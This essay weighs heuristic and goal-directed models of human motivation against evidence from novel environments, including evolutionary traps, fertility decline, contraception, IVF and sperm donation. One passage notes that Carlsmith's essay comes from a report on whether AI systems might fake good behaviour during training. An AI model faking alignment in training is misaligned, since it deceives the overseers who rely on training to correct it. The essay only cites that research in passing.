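# Human goal pursuit in novel environments as evidence about how motivation works

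## Two models of motivation and how a new environment tells them apart

Human motivation is the set of processes that lead people to want things and to act to get them. Part of it is inherited. Biologists explain hunger, sexual desire, attachment to children and concern for one's standing by natural selection, since ancestors whose drives led them to eat, mate and look after their young left more descendants. An *evolved drive* is a motivation whose basic machinery natural selection shaped, and the *ancestral environment* is the range of conditions under which this happened. *Inclusive fitness* is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting effects on relatives as well as on its own offspring.

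Most people now live well outside those ancestral conditions. They eat food made in factories, have sex without conceiving, and spend years on aims, such as a doctorate, that no ancestor could have had. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, called such environments "natural experiments" on human nature. The description is apt because theories of motivation that make the same predictions for ancestral conditions can make different ones for new environments. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued from the same human evidence, but it is worth understanding first as evidence about people.

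### The two models

On the *heuristic-bundle model*, behaviour comes from many local rules, each with its own triggers, and nothing in the head represents an overall goal. A rule responds to a *cue*: a feature, such as sweetness, that predicted a useful outcome, such as energy, in the past. In a situation s, each available action a gets a score:

score(a, s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · hᵢ(a, s)

Here hᵢ(a, s) is how strongly rule i favours action a in situation s, and wᵢ(s) is the rule's weight in that situation. A rule for reaching toward sweet things might have a weight of 1 in a hungry person and close to 0 after a large meal. A rule for backing away from snake-like shapes has no weight until such a shape comes into view. The person takes the action with the highest sum, which contains no term for the action's consequences. Reaching for sweet things used to lead to a full stomach, which explains why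 the rule exists, but a person can follow it without knowing that.

On the *explicit-goal model*, a person represents a desired outcome and chooses whatever action they expect to bring it about. The quantity to maximise is now a sum over possible outcomes o:

value(a, s) = Σₒ P(o | a, s) · U(o)

P(o | a, s) is the probability of outcome o if the person takes action a in situation s, and U(o) is how much the person wants that outcome. A walk to a distant tree with an even chance of yielding 80 units of energy is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40, which is more than a guaranteed 10 units from a nearby bush. P represents beliefs and U represents desires, so news can change behaviour immediately. Someone who hears that the distant tree is bare lowers P and stays at home, without first making a failed trip.

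Researchers who study reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, make a similar distinction. A "model-free" learner relies on stored values for actions it has already tried in situations it has already met. A "model-based" learner keeps a record of which actions lead to which states and which states bring reward, and can use that record to plan when the environment changes. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* describes the contrast this way but objects that no coherent theory explains how the two systems work or interact. That objection is fair against anyone who treats the two models as separate systems in the brain, but the models still make different predictions as descriptions of pure cases.

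### A foraging example

Suppose a forager who has only ever eaten fruit and leaves finds a diet drink and plain bread. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | Sweetness | Energy | When available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit | 8 | 80 | Old |
| Leaves | 1 | 10 | Old |
| Diet drink | 9 | 0 | New |
| Plain bread | 2 | 90 | New |

Among the old options, energy is ten times sweetness. A forager with the single rule "take the sweetest thing" scores fruit at 8 and leaves at 1, and eats the fruit. A forager who plans for energy values fruit at 80 and leaves at 10, and also eats the fruit. Because they eat the same food, an observer could not tell them apart by their meals, and selection could not favour one over the other for what it eats. The two foragers will make the same choices in any environment where the cue, sweetness, ranks the available options in the same order as the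 outcome, energy.

Among the new options, the sweetest no longer provides the most energy. The sweetness rule gives the drink the top score, 9, and the forager who follows it goes hungry. The energy-planner values bread at 90 and takes it. So far this looks like a clean test, since only the rule-follower chooses badly.

Taking the drink does not prove that a forager follows the simple rule, because a forager that plans would also take it if its goal were sweetness. Such a forager sets U equal to sweetness and works out which action will bring the most of it. Nor does taking the bread prove that a forager plans. Once a forager has tried everything, a rule such as "take whatever was most filling last time" also leads to the bread.

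The *content question* is whether an organism pursues the outcome that selection favoured or a cue or proxy for that outcome. The *mechanism question* is whether it does so through fixed responses to cues or through flexible planning. Choosing the drink shows that the organism pursues sweetness, but does not show which mechanism it uses.

A misfire is good evidence about the content of a goal only when the chooser knows, or has had every chance to learn, what the option delivers. Suppose the energy-planner has learned from a lifetime of eating fruit and leaves that each point of sweetness brings ten units of energy. Faced with the new options for the first time, this forager predicts 90 units from the drink and 20 from the bread, and picks the drink because of a false belief about which has more energy. After a few meals that provide no energy, the energy-planner should correct the belief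 and choose differently, whereas a forager who wants sweetness will keep choosing the drink. Human cases are often better evidence than animal ones because people can read on a label what a food contains.

Ecologists call this kind of failure in wild animals an evolutionary trap. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, define it as a dissociation between the cues that organisms use to make a decision and the outcomes that normally go with those cues. Like the forager who overvalues the drink and passes over the bread, animals can overvalue bad options or undervalue good ones. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists overuse of poor habitat and toxic food as well as neglect of good habitat and resources. Writers on humans more often use the term "mismatch", as *Evolution of the polycrisis* points out, and count the overconsumption of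 sugar as an example. Another term is *adaptive lag*, which means that evolved traits fail to keep up with a fast change in the environment.

An environment can produce such a failure even if only some of its features are new. Symons calls an environment evolutionarily novel if at least one feature to which the species is adapted lies outside its long-term historical range. A supermarket is new in some ways, but gravity and the geometry of space have not changed, so we do not expect human depth perception to fail there.

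### What would answer the mechanism question

The two sweetness-seekers differ in how flexibly they choose means. Suppose the drink is locked in a box and the key hangs in a tree that the forager has never had a reason to climb. A forager with only the sweetness rule has no reason to fetch the key, because the key isn't sweet, but a planner who understands locks climbs the tree to get it. The means must be new to the forager, since practice could build a separate rule for fetching keys. A planner who passes this test is still planning to get a drink with no energy in it, so an organism can be skilled at choosing means while pursuing an end that does it no good.

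Experimental psychologists have turned the same idea into criteria. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and if the outcome is desirable at the moment of choice. *GOALIATH* credits the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson with naming much the same pair the "belief criterion" and the "desire criterion", which correspond to P and U in the explicit-goal formula. *Hierarchical Action Control* turns the criteria into a test, in which an experimenter changes what the action causes, changes what the result is worth, and checks whether behaviour follows both changes. An action that fails this test is not goal-directed, but insensitivity to these changes is not enough to show that it is a habit.

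The two questions need separate answers for any modern behaviour, from a couple's use of the pill to a runner's training plan. Much of the confusion about what the human case proves comes from answering one and treating the other as settled.

### Three levels at which to ascribe a goal

The content question can also have several answers for a single act, because observers ascribe goals at different levels. When a student skips dinner to finish a medical school application, a biologist might say the goal is reproductive success, a psychologist might say it is status, and the student would say it is a place at medical school.

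Fitness is the most remote of these levels. The next level is the objects of evolved drives, such as food, sex, children and status. The last is the aims that a person adopts, which may serve a drive, ignore it or work against it. Skipping dinner for the application fails to satisfy hunger but serves an adopted aim, so whether it counts as a success depends on the level used to judge it.

In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, the biologist Richard Alexander described how many steps can separate people's goals from reproduction. People may seek a good reputation because it tends to bring power, which tends to bring wealth, which pays for raising a family. They may vehemently deny that reproduction is the point. Each link is a correlation that held in some past environment and can fail in a new one.

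Researchers also disagree about which level should supply the standard for judging behaviour. *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans, 2001) reports that the psychologists Stanovich and West separate evolutionary rationality from normative rationality and assign the mind's "System 2" processes mainly to the normative kind. In *Adaptationism*, Cosmides and Tooby (2021) object to measuring human rationality by methods devised for modern goals, such as producing scientific knowledge, and say that these are the wrong goals to measure it by from an evolutionary perspective. Neither position settles what people are pursuing. The choice of level affects whether contraception counts as a mistake, but it has no bearing on whether a given couple is trying to have a child.

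*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It identifies problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in an agent's internal states. The foraging example gives this view some support, since several combinations of goal, belief and rule produce the same choice. But those combinations produce different choices when the options, the information or the available means change. Observing behaviour after such changes can therefore rule out some of the combinations, even if no test ever isolates a single true description.

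### Adaptation-executers

The best-known statement about the level of fitness comes from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a set of adaptations. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than as "fitness-maximizers". They argued that natural selection acted over many generations on the mechanisms that people inherit, and that these mechanisms, together with input from the environment, produce what people do now. Selection cannot adjust an organism's behaviour to suit its present situation.

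Their example is a woman, Susan, salting her eggs. Someone who thinks of organisms as striving for fitness asks how salting them increases her fitness. An adaptationist asks what sort of salt-preference mechanism, if any, Susan has, and how it suited the need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, the epoch in which most of human evolution took place. The adaptationist's question has a sensible answer even if the salt is now bad for her.

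This thesis allows for mechanisms that seek goals, though readers sometimes take it as an endorsement of the heuristic-bundle model. Tooby and Cosmides thought it probable that some evolved mechanisms work by seeking goals, and gave "stay warm" and "protect your infant" as examples of goals such a mechanism might contain. A person who plans a week ahead to keep an infant warm is executing an adaptation just as much as one who blinks at a puff of air. They denied that any mechanism has maximising fitness as a mentally represented goal, so their thesis answers the content question at the level of fitness.

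In *The Past Explains the Present*, an earlier article on emotion, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) observed that selection works through feedback and so resembles goal-seeking, which makes it easy to go from "evolution maximises fitness" to the mistaken claim that "organisms try to maximise fitness". They defined a real goal-seeking system as one that regulates behaviour to achieve a state of the world that it represents internally, whereas the evolutionary process represents nothing. They added that, except by chance, behaviour stays adaptive only to the extent that the present resembles the past in the respects that matter to the mechanism. They applied this to planning as well, since a planner has to sort new situations into categories that selection also shaped. On that view, even the forager who goes to fetch the key may be relying on categories shaped by past environments.

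### The dispute over measuring fitness

Symons's 1990 article argued against researchers who measured whether behaviour is currently adaptive, meaning that it leaves more offspring than the alternatives. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had suggested that varied social systems might all express one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Crook and Crook had collected reproductive records of Tibetans who did and did not marry polyandrously (one wife with several husbands), and tested the prediction that people try, consciously or not, to optimise their reproductive success.

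Symons mainly objected that such counts reveal almost nothing about the mind. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who do not, but nobody would study vision and movement by correlating truck avoidance with family size. Conversely, a trait can be an adaptation and do harm now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it currently helps anyone reproduce. The conditions that the Crooks cited for Tibetan polyandry included landlords, monasteries and taxation, none of which had existed long enough to shape a mechanism.

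Symons also thought a general fitness-maximising rule was impossible. He compared it to a chess program consisting only of the rule "win", an analogy he borrowed from Paul Turke, one of his opponents. The analogy shows why a mind containing only that rule would fail, since "win" does not specify a move. It is a weaker argument that no mind could have fitness as a goal. Chess programs do have winning as a goal, along with a great deal of other machinery for finding moves. Similarly, a person who has read some biology could decide to leave as many descendants as possible and plan accordingly, but hardly anyone does. Symons noted that most people consciously choose to have many fewer children than they know they could have, which is a stronger argument than the analogy.

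Symons discusses the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that would last twelve hours. Smoking damaged their health and left the men with fewer material goods, and wealthier men were more likely to obtain wives. Symons saw this as an opportunity to learn which brain mechanisms the drugs act on. The journey is also hard to describe as a fixed response to a cue, because the smokers used travel, labour and exchange to get something that did nothing for their fitness. Bailey was not testing for planning, and a regular trip can become a routine, but the case shows why a misfire should not automatically count as evidence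 for the heuristic-bundle model.

Alexander, writing in the same journal that year, defended the study of behaviour and its consequences. He argued that selection acts on mechanisms only through the behaviour they cause, so an investigator has to begin with behaviour and a reasonable guess about its function. He also doubted that the human environment had changed as much as people assume, since the pressures that formed the human mind were mainly social and people still live among other people. Turke replied that recording where behaviour is and is not adaptive is a good way to find out which cues the mechanisms use.

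Much of this disagreement was about method. Reviewing it a quarter of a century later in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) sided with the researchers who measured fertility. They agreed, however, that organisms have no general-purpose mechanism for maximising fitness, and said that most other behavioural ecologists think so too. They complained that evolutionary psychologists often assert a mismatch without measuring fertility, so their claim that modern behaviour is maladaptive is only an assumption. *Darwin in Mind* also calls for such claims to be checked, and cites the enormous growth of the human population since the last ice age as a sign that people cannot have been doing everything wrong. Symons had already reported the same point from Tooby.

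The forager's case requires both measurement and the study of design. Measurements, such as those in the table's energy column, establish that the cue no longer predicts the outcome. The study of design investigates whether the organism is following the cue or the outcome. Without the measurements, behavior that still achieves the outcome may be mistaken for a misfire.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

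The two models are pure types, and actual people may fit neither. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to describe what lies between them. The essay is part of a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, but much of it concerns human psychology.

Carlsmith describes a cleanly goal-directed mind as having a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of a picture of the world, an ability to work out means to ends, and other abilities. If a different goal is put in the slot, the same engine pursues it. In a messy mind, goal-directed behaviour emerges from a tangle of locally activated heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say where the goals stop and the beliefs or skills begin.

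In the explicit-goal model, the goal U is separate from P, which holds what the forager knows about trees, boxes and keys. If sweetness replaces energy in U, the forager can still use all of that knowledge. The heuristic bundle has no separate term for the goal. Each product wᵢ(s) · hᵢ(a, s) combines what used to be true of the world with what used to be worth having, so redirecting the forager would mean changing the rules one by one.

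Carlsmith suspects that humans fall somewhere between the clean and messy models. As the clean model suggests, a person can take on an arbitrary task, reason about how to do it and often do a decent job on the first attempt. But people also act in messier ways. Someone who didn't want a cookie may walk past the jar and start reaching into it before noticing. Traders and therapists rely on trained intuition, and people follow maxims such as "honesty is the best policy" without calculating when honesty pays. Advocates of shard theory, which describes values as collections of influences triggered by context, emphasise this messy side of human behaviour. In an earlier book, Symons similarly described a mix of planning and habit. He called the human organism "an active assessor and planner", but thought consciousness was reserved for what is rare, difficult or in the future, while everyday matters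 become habit.

Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect a mixture of planning and heuristics. Pressure to cope with many different environments favours explicit reasoning about means, while pressure to act quickly and with little effort in a narrow range of environments favours local heuristics. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same rules would fail in cryptocurrency. If that is right, heuristics should dominate in situations that were repetitive for a person or their ancestors, and planning should appear in situations that varied.

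The mixture of goal and engine affects how well people pursue goals they have chosen for other reasons. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal-rights advocate who wants to donate his wages, and Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the tasks. If goal and engine were cleanly separate, the two should do equally well. Carlsmith expects Fred to do better, because Bob's compassion would slow and distract him however sincerely he wanted the money. The handicap is not always large, since spies can serve for years in governments they despise.

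Carlsmith says he is not fully clear on the distinction and warns that it can confuse levels of description. Even a cleanly goal-directed computation consists of small local steps that have no goals of their own, so finding simple parts in the brain would not show that the whole lacks goals. He treats the distinction as a spectrum with "sphex-ish" behaviour at one end, named after *Sphex*, a digger wasp famous for repeating a fixed routine when an experimenter disturbs it. The practical test of where behaviour falls on the spectrum is to change the circumstances and see whether it still promotes the same goal. The same person's behaviour may fall at different points for eating, sex and career.

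## Contraception, falling birth rates and the wish for children

The desire for sex is the usual example of a human motive that no longer reliably serves its evolved function. The standard argument is that sex led to children often enough in ancestral environments for selection to favour a desire for sex without also favouring a wish to leave descendants. Modern contraception then let couples have sex without conceiving. Because couples still wanted sex while birth rates fell, proponents conclude that sex was what people had wanted all along.

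Sex corresponds to sweetness in the foraging example, and a child corresponds to energy. Couples on the pill know that it prevents conception, so a false belief that sex will produce a child cannot explain why they have it. This shows that a desire for sex is not a disguised desire for offspring.

The argument does not imply that contraception caused the fall in birth rates, or that humans have no separate evolved wish for children. People often draw both conclusions from it, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks.

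### How far fertility has fallen

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if birth rates at each age stayed at this year's levels. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself if few children die, and a higher rate if many do. The world average has fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 today, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026). Two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is too low to sustain the population.

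The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that humanity's fertility rate is now probably below replacement for the first time, whereas the United Nations expects this to happen about two decades from now. They put the global replacement rate near 2.20 children per woman, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 and had recovered only to 0.80 by 2025. At 0.80, a hundred women have eighty children, about 39 of them girls, and if those girls have children at the same rate, they will have about 15 daughters. Singapore's rate was 0.87 in 2025, down from 1.24 a decade earlier.

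An annual fertility rate can exaggerate the decline, because women who postpone having children lower this year's births even if they eventually have as many. Postponement accounts for some of Europe's lowest rates in the 1990s, which rose again when postponement slowed. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) lists 55 countries and territories whose rate had dropped under 1.5 by 2006. Forty of these recovered by 0.2 or more after reaching their lowest point, but 32 of the forty have since gone back under 1.5. Delay alone is therefore a poor explanation of why fertility stays low.

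The recent fall in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries since 1950, separating a shared component from country-specific trends. The shared component peaked in 1978. Country-specific trends now drive fertility down, and 219 of them are negative, with none levelling off. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider smartphones, housing prices and changing norms as explanations, and are left with norms "more by elimination than by conviction". They conjecture that modernity itself, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They call this speculative, and it is hard to test because modernity has reached nearly every country.

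They also point out that children come in whole numbers, so a small change in what people do can move the average a long way. Take two invented groups of a hundred women:

| Number of children | Women in group A | Women in group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 25 |
| One | 20 | 30 |
| Two | 50 | 35 |
| Three | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Group B would shrink quickly without migration, yet three-quarters of its women are mothers. A very low birth rate is compatible with most people wanting and having a child, but it is much harder to reconcile with people wanting as many descendants as possible.

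### Family limitation before the pill

*The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, tentatively links the 1978 peak to birth control, acting with a lag, and adds that birth control has been harder to obtain than superficial accounts suggest. Contraceptives may well have sped up the decline, but they cannot have started it. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* (Alvergne and Stevens, 2021) points out that the European shift from high to low fertility began around two centuries before the pill went on sale. Many of the couples in such declines relied on withdrawal, according to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016). Colleran, an anthropologist, thinks that all populations have probably tried to control their reproduction in some way.

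Access to modern contraceptives does not guarantee small families either. People can obtain them in many parts of sub-Saharan Africa where fertility remains high, and women there who use them often have more children than women who do not. Many of these women use contraception to space births. Alvergne and Stevens report that women in rural Gambia use it to recover between births and strengthen their bodies for later ones. Contraceptive use is therefore not always an attempt to have fewer children.

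Birth spacing is also much older than the pill. !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer in areas with many predators, which delays the next conception, according to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*. Some foraging societies have limited family size by infanticide. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Ethnographers estimate that the Ache of Paraguay killed about one child in five. The reasons were usually practical, since a mother who is often on the move cannot carry several small children.

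These practices suggest a different account of the modern case. Perhaps selection gave people separate desires to have children and to look after them, rather than relying on the desire for sex to produce descendants. On this account, people also evolved competing desires and a way of weighing them all that responds to circumstances. Children in foraging societies depend on adults well into their teens, and families are small. Farmers can put children to work early and have more of them. Parents in a modern city are closer to the foragers, because they pay for two decades of upbringing and get no labour in return, so the same way of weighing desires would lead them to have small families too.

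Part of this is clearly right, because human infants die if nobody feeds them. A desire for sex could therefore never have been enough, and selection must also have favoured some motive for keeping children alive. The standard argument is wrong where it relies on sex being the only link between what people wanted and the descendants they left.

The rest of the account does not remove the mismatch, because the same way of weighing children against other things can affect fitness very differently in different surroundings. A forager who gave up a newborn may have saved a two-year-old. A couple in Seoul who stop at one child are not saving that child from starvation, and they will have fewer descendants than their neighbours with three unless the only child has an unusually large family. If people still weigh children as their ancestors did, that way of weighing may itself be poorly adapted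 to modern conditions.

### Three evolutionary explanations

Colleran compares the three main ways evolutionary researchers explain low fertility. The simplest, *adaptive lag*, is that people evolved to strive for sex and status, without any particular concern for family size, and that two hundred years of abundance is too short a time for selection to have changed this. Many evolutionary psychologists take this view, but Colleran found almost no theoretical work that develops it for fertility. In its current form, it does not explain why fertility began to fall without modern contraceptives, or why the rate is about 0.8 children per woman in South Korea and considerably higher in other rich countries.

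Human behavioural ecologists look instead at costs and benefits. They suppose that people evolved to judge these reasonably well in a range of environments, and ask how the trade-offs have changed. Humans have always needed a lot of skill and knowledge, which these researchers call "embodied capital", to make a living, and parents supply much of it. In a labour market that rewards schooling, parents can spend almost without limit on each child, so two well-equipped children may seem a better use of the family's resources than four poorly equipped ones. Researchers call this a trade-off between the quantity of children and their "quality", meaning their prospects. Inherited wealth can have a similar effect, because dividing an estate among many heirs may leave each of them unable to marry well.

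This explanation has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, small families eventually leave more descendants, so low fertility is a successful long-run strategy. In the weak form, investing heavily in each child used to lead to more descendants and no longer does, but parents still invest. Colleran notes that the weak form is partly based on the logic of adaptive lag. It differs mainly in the drive that has misfired, which is parents' care and ambition.

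Cultural evolution researchers start from the fact that people learn from one another. Copying successful people is usually easier than working everything out for oneself, but a learner may copy the wrong thing. Most people can become parents, but only one person can become chief executive of a company. If those who reach the top have delayed or given up having children to get there, their admirers may copy their small families along with their other behaviour. Teachers are a similar case, because they teach many children who are not their own to value education, and have often made the same sacrifices for it.

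Theorists have modelled this idea. Colleran describes a model by Ihara and Feldman in which parents pass on a taste for education, and education increases the influence of teachers relative to parents. A preference for small families can then spread along with schooling, faster than it could by passing from parent to child. In a model by Kendal and colleagues, this preference can spread even when natural selection strongly favours large families, if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. But children of large families are more numerous, so if they reliably inherited their parents' preferences, those preferences would eventually dominate. In a model by Kolk and colleagues, low fertility persists only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing.

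The evidence for cultural transmission is suggestive, but it doesn't show specifically that people copy those with prestige. In rural Poland, the characteristics of a woman's community and social network predicted her fertility better than her own characteristics did. However, Alvergne and Stevens report that there is no direct causal evidence that prestige spreads small families. They also found little support for the related proposal that relatives encourage births and that modern life weakens their influence. In Tanzania, for example, women with maternal kin were more likely to use contraception.

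Cultural and economic explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same behaviour. A mother who has two children after seeing a prosperous neighbour do so may be imitating the neighbour, or she may have learned from the neighbour what small families can achieve. If she is imitating, she got her aim from a local rule ("do as successful people do") but may then pursue it by careful planning. In that case, the heuristic-bundle model might describe how she came to want two children, and the explicit-goal model how she avoids having more.

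### Do small families pay off later?

The strong form of the cost-benefit explanation makes a prediction that researchers can check, because having fewer children now would have to lead to more descendants later. The number of descendants in a later generation is, roughly,

descendants = n × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₜ

where n is the number of children a person has, k₁ is the average number of children each of those children has, and so on for t further generations. Compare a family of two with a family of four. To draw level in grandchildren, each child in the small family must have twice as many children as each child in the large one. If the advantage lasts for three further generations, it has to be about 26 per cent in each, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. These are large advantages, and a study that follows families over several generations should be able to find them.

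In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and all their descendants. They measured social and economic success by school marks, university attendance and household income. They measured reproductive success by survival to adulthood, marriage before 40 and number of offspring up to 2009, according to the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012).

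Children from small families and children of better-off parents had better marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more. Having few children helped most in families that were already well off. The benefits reached the grandchildren and great-grandchildren, but beyond the first generation of offspring, small family size and parental wealth either made no difference to reproductive success or slightly reduced it. The number of children a person had strongly predicted how many descendants that person would have in the long run.

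The study is observational, so parents who chose small families may have differed in other ways from parents who did not. This weakens the finding about school marks more than the finding that small families did not lead to more descendants, because a reproductive benefit would be hidden only if some other trait of these parents had cancelled it out. A more serious limitation is that many of the great-grandchildren were still children in 2009. Sweden also has low child mortality and a relatively equal society, so being well provided for improves a child's chance of survival less there than it would elsewhere.

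A defender of the long-run strategy could therefore argue that the benefit comes later, perhaps in some crisis that only rich families survive. Theorists have modelled this possibility, but Colleran reports that the conditions under which small, late-breeding families prevail have been extremely hard to produce. Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, used genealogies from parish records in two places in the Swiss canton of Glarus to estimate how much 2,230 people born between the late sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries had contributed to the local gene pool about ten generations later.

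A person's number of grandchildren was the best predictor of this contribution, and the number of children explained 30 per cent less of the variation. But the number of children was an unbiased predictor. Young and colleagues found that it did not overestimate the contribution of people who had many children, as it would have if having a large family had reduced each child's prospects. The data come from farming communities without modern schooling, so they cannot be used to predict what will become of today's small families. The findings do make it less likely that counting children misses some large benefit that takes centuries to appear.

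*When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports contrary evidence from another historical population. Using church records that cover three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, it finds a trade-off between the number and quality of offspring. The trade-off was in reproduction itself, so the most fertile mothers gained less fitness than their number of births would suggest. This helps explain the psychology behind modern low fertility, though it does not show that low fertility is adaptive today. If extra births sometimes harmed the prospects of children already born, selection could have favoured parents who limited births when they saw that resources were short.

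This evidence counts against the strong form of the explanation. Colleran says that low-fertility families would at some point have to "cash in" their advantage by having more descendants, and that nobody has found them doing so. The weak form fits the evidence better. Swedish parents with small families behaved as though they cared about their children's position in society, and they got what they seemed to want. In traditional populations, wealth and status usually bring more descendants, so a child's social position is a cue in the same sense as sweetness. Parents still pursue it even though it no longer goes with reproductive success. Contraception made that mismatch easier to act on but did not create it.

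### Contraception as planned behaviour

Using the contraceptive pill is closer to deliberate planning than to a misdirected reflex. The pill has no taste or smell that any evolved drive responds to, and its result is that no baby is born several months later. A couple who use it have to understand how conception works and care about a future they can only imagine. The standard argument is about what people want, but writers sometimes mistakenly extend it to how people pursue what they want.

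Contraceptive use also meets the two criteria for goal-directed action. A woman who learns that her method is unreliable can change to another without first becoming pregnant, so her behaviour depends on her beliefs about what the action does. When a couple decide that they would like a child, they stop using contraception because preventing pregnancy has lost its value to them, and they don't need months of disappointment to unlearn the habit. Taking a pill every morning may become automatic, but people usually start and stop deliberately.

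Women who give up contraception for other reasons show how many considerations a plan can involve. Worldwide, about one in five women who have used modern methods stop while they still want to delay or avoid pregnancy. The leading reason is side effects, though some stop because they have heard that hormonal methods cause infertility. Alvergne and Stevens connect such decisions to the trade-off between having children now and other things that matter to a woman's life and future reproduction. A woman who avoids the pill for fear of infertility is trying to protect her chance of having children later, even though she makes an unwanted pregnancy more likely now. She is acting on her belief as a planner would, even if the belief is false.

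Sexual desire itself fits the heuristic-bundle model better. People become aroused without calculating the consequences, and in the moment they may ignore a plan they made when calm. A couple who keep condoms at home but sometimes don't use them have a goal about family size and a drive that can override it. Contraception is attractive partly because it lets them satisfy the drive without giving up the goal.

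### New means of having children

Many people who can have sex but cannot conceive are distressed and go to great lengths to have a child, so sex is not all they want. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is the clearest case. The patient injects hormones for days so that several eggs ripen at once, a doctor collects the eggs with a needle, an embryologist fertilises them in a dish, and the doctor places an embryo in the womb. Our ancestors did nothing like this, and no step requires sex. Since the birth of Louise Brown in 1978, IVF has led to more than ten million births.

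Patients often continue treatment after failed cycles. If each cycle had a 30 per cent chance of producing a baby, to take a round figure for illustration, about a third of couples willing to try three times would still be without a baby afterwards (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent). Someone who relied only on how well an action had worked so far would lose interest with each failure. A planner who believes that the next attempt has a similar chance has the same reason to try as before, until age, money or exhaustion changes the calculation. Some couples do stop early, often because the treatment is hard to bear. Others may continue because they cannot face abandoning a goal they have chosen, so persistence alone does not prove good planning. But even reaching a first cycle takes a long series of unfamiliar steps toward an outcome that the person can describe in advance.

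IVF patients don't represent everyone, because they want children badly enough to seek treatment. The psychologists Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal found in a 2022 survey that about 22 per cent of adults in Michigan neither had children nor wanted them. Other desires or circumstances must therefore be able to outweigh any evolved wish for children. But the fact that some people don't want children is not evidence that everyone else only wants sex.

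What the others want is still not obvious. "Having a child" can mean passing on one's genes or bringing up a child, and the two nearly always came together until recently. New medical and legal arrangements separate them:

| Option | Genetic offspring | A child to bring up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IVF with the couple's own eggs and sperm | Yes, for both | Yes |
| IVF with a donor's egg or sperm | Yes, for one partner | Yes |
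| Adoption of an unrelated child | No | Yes |
| Donating sperm to strangers | Yes | No |

Sperm donation is the easiest way men have ever had to father many children, since donors don't have to support them. Yet sperm banks have to recruit donors, and they commonly pay them or cover their expenses. If men wanted descendants as such, they would compete to donate, and the banks could charge them. Legal limits partly explain why donors do not have enormous families, but even the British limit of ten families per donor would give most men far more children than they will otherwise have, and few apply. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating to new parents, and the case made news because hardly anyone donates on that scale.

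Adoption is the reverse case, because adoptive parents may wait for years and then spend two decades raising a child who does nothing for their inclusive fitness. Many would have preferred a genetic child and adopted when they could not have one, which suggests that relatedness matters to them. This is weak evidence, though, because adoption is slow and uncertain, and a couple might try IVF first for those reasons alone. Choices about donor eggs and sperm are better evidence. When treatment with their own eggs and sperm has failed, some couples accept a donor so that they can still go through pregnancy and bring up a child from birth, while others refuse and remain childless. Being parents evidently matters more than the missing genetic tie to the couples who accept, but the tie seems to be part of the goal for some of those who refuse.

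An evolved desire to bring up children could produce most of this. In ancestral environments, most infants in a person's care were probably relatives, so a desire to look after them would have served inclusive fitness without the person having any concept of genes. The same desire would still operate when the child is unrelated. Adoption would then be a misfire of the same type as taking the sweet drink, though few people would call it a mistake. The wish for children could also come from culture. Where everyone expects a married couple to have children, the couple may be seeking approval and a recognised place among other families, and they could want this as strongly as anything they evolved to want. The effort that IVF patients make is consistent with either explanation, because it shows only how much they want to be parents.

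The evidence best supports the view that people pursue sex, children to bring up, and a good position for themselves and those children, all of which used to lead to descendants. They weigh these goals against one another and against the drawbacks, and social norms affect the result. Hardly anyone pursues a large number of descendants for its own sake. Sperm donation is better evidence for this than the pill, because a couple on the pill may only be postponing a family, whereas a man who doesn't donate sperm is passing up descendants he could have with almost no effort or expense.

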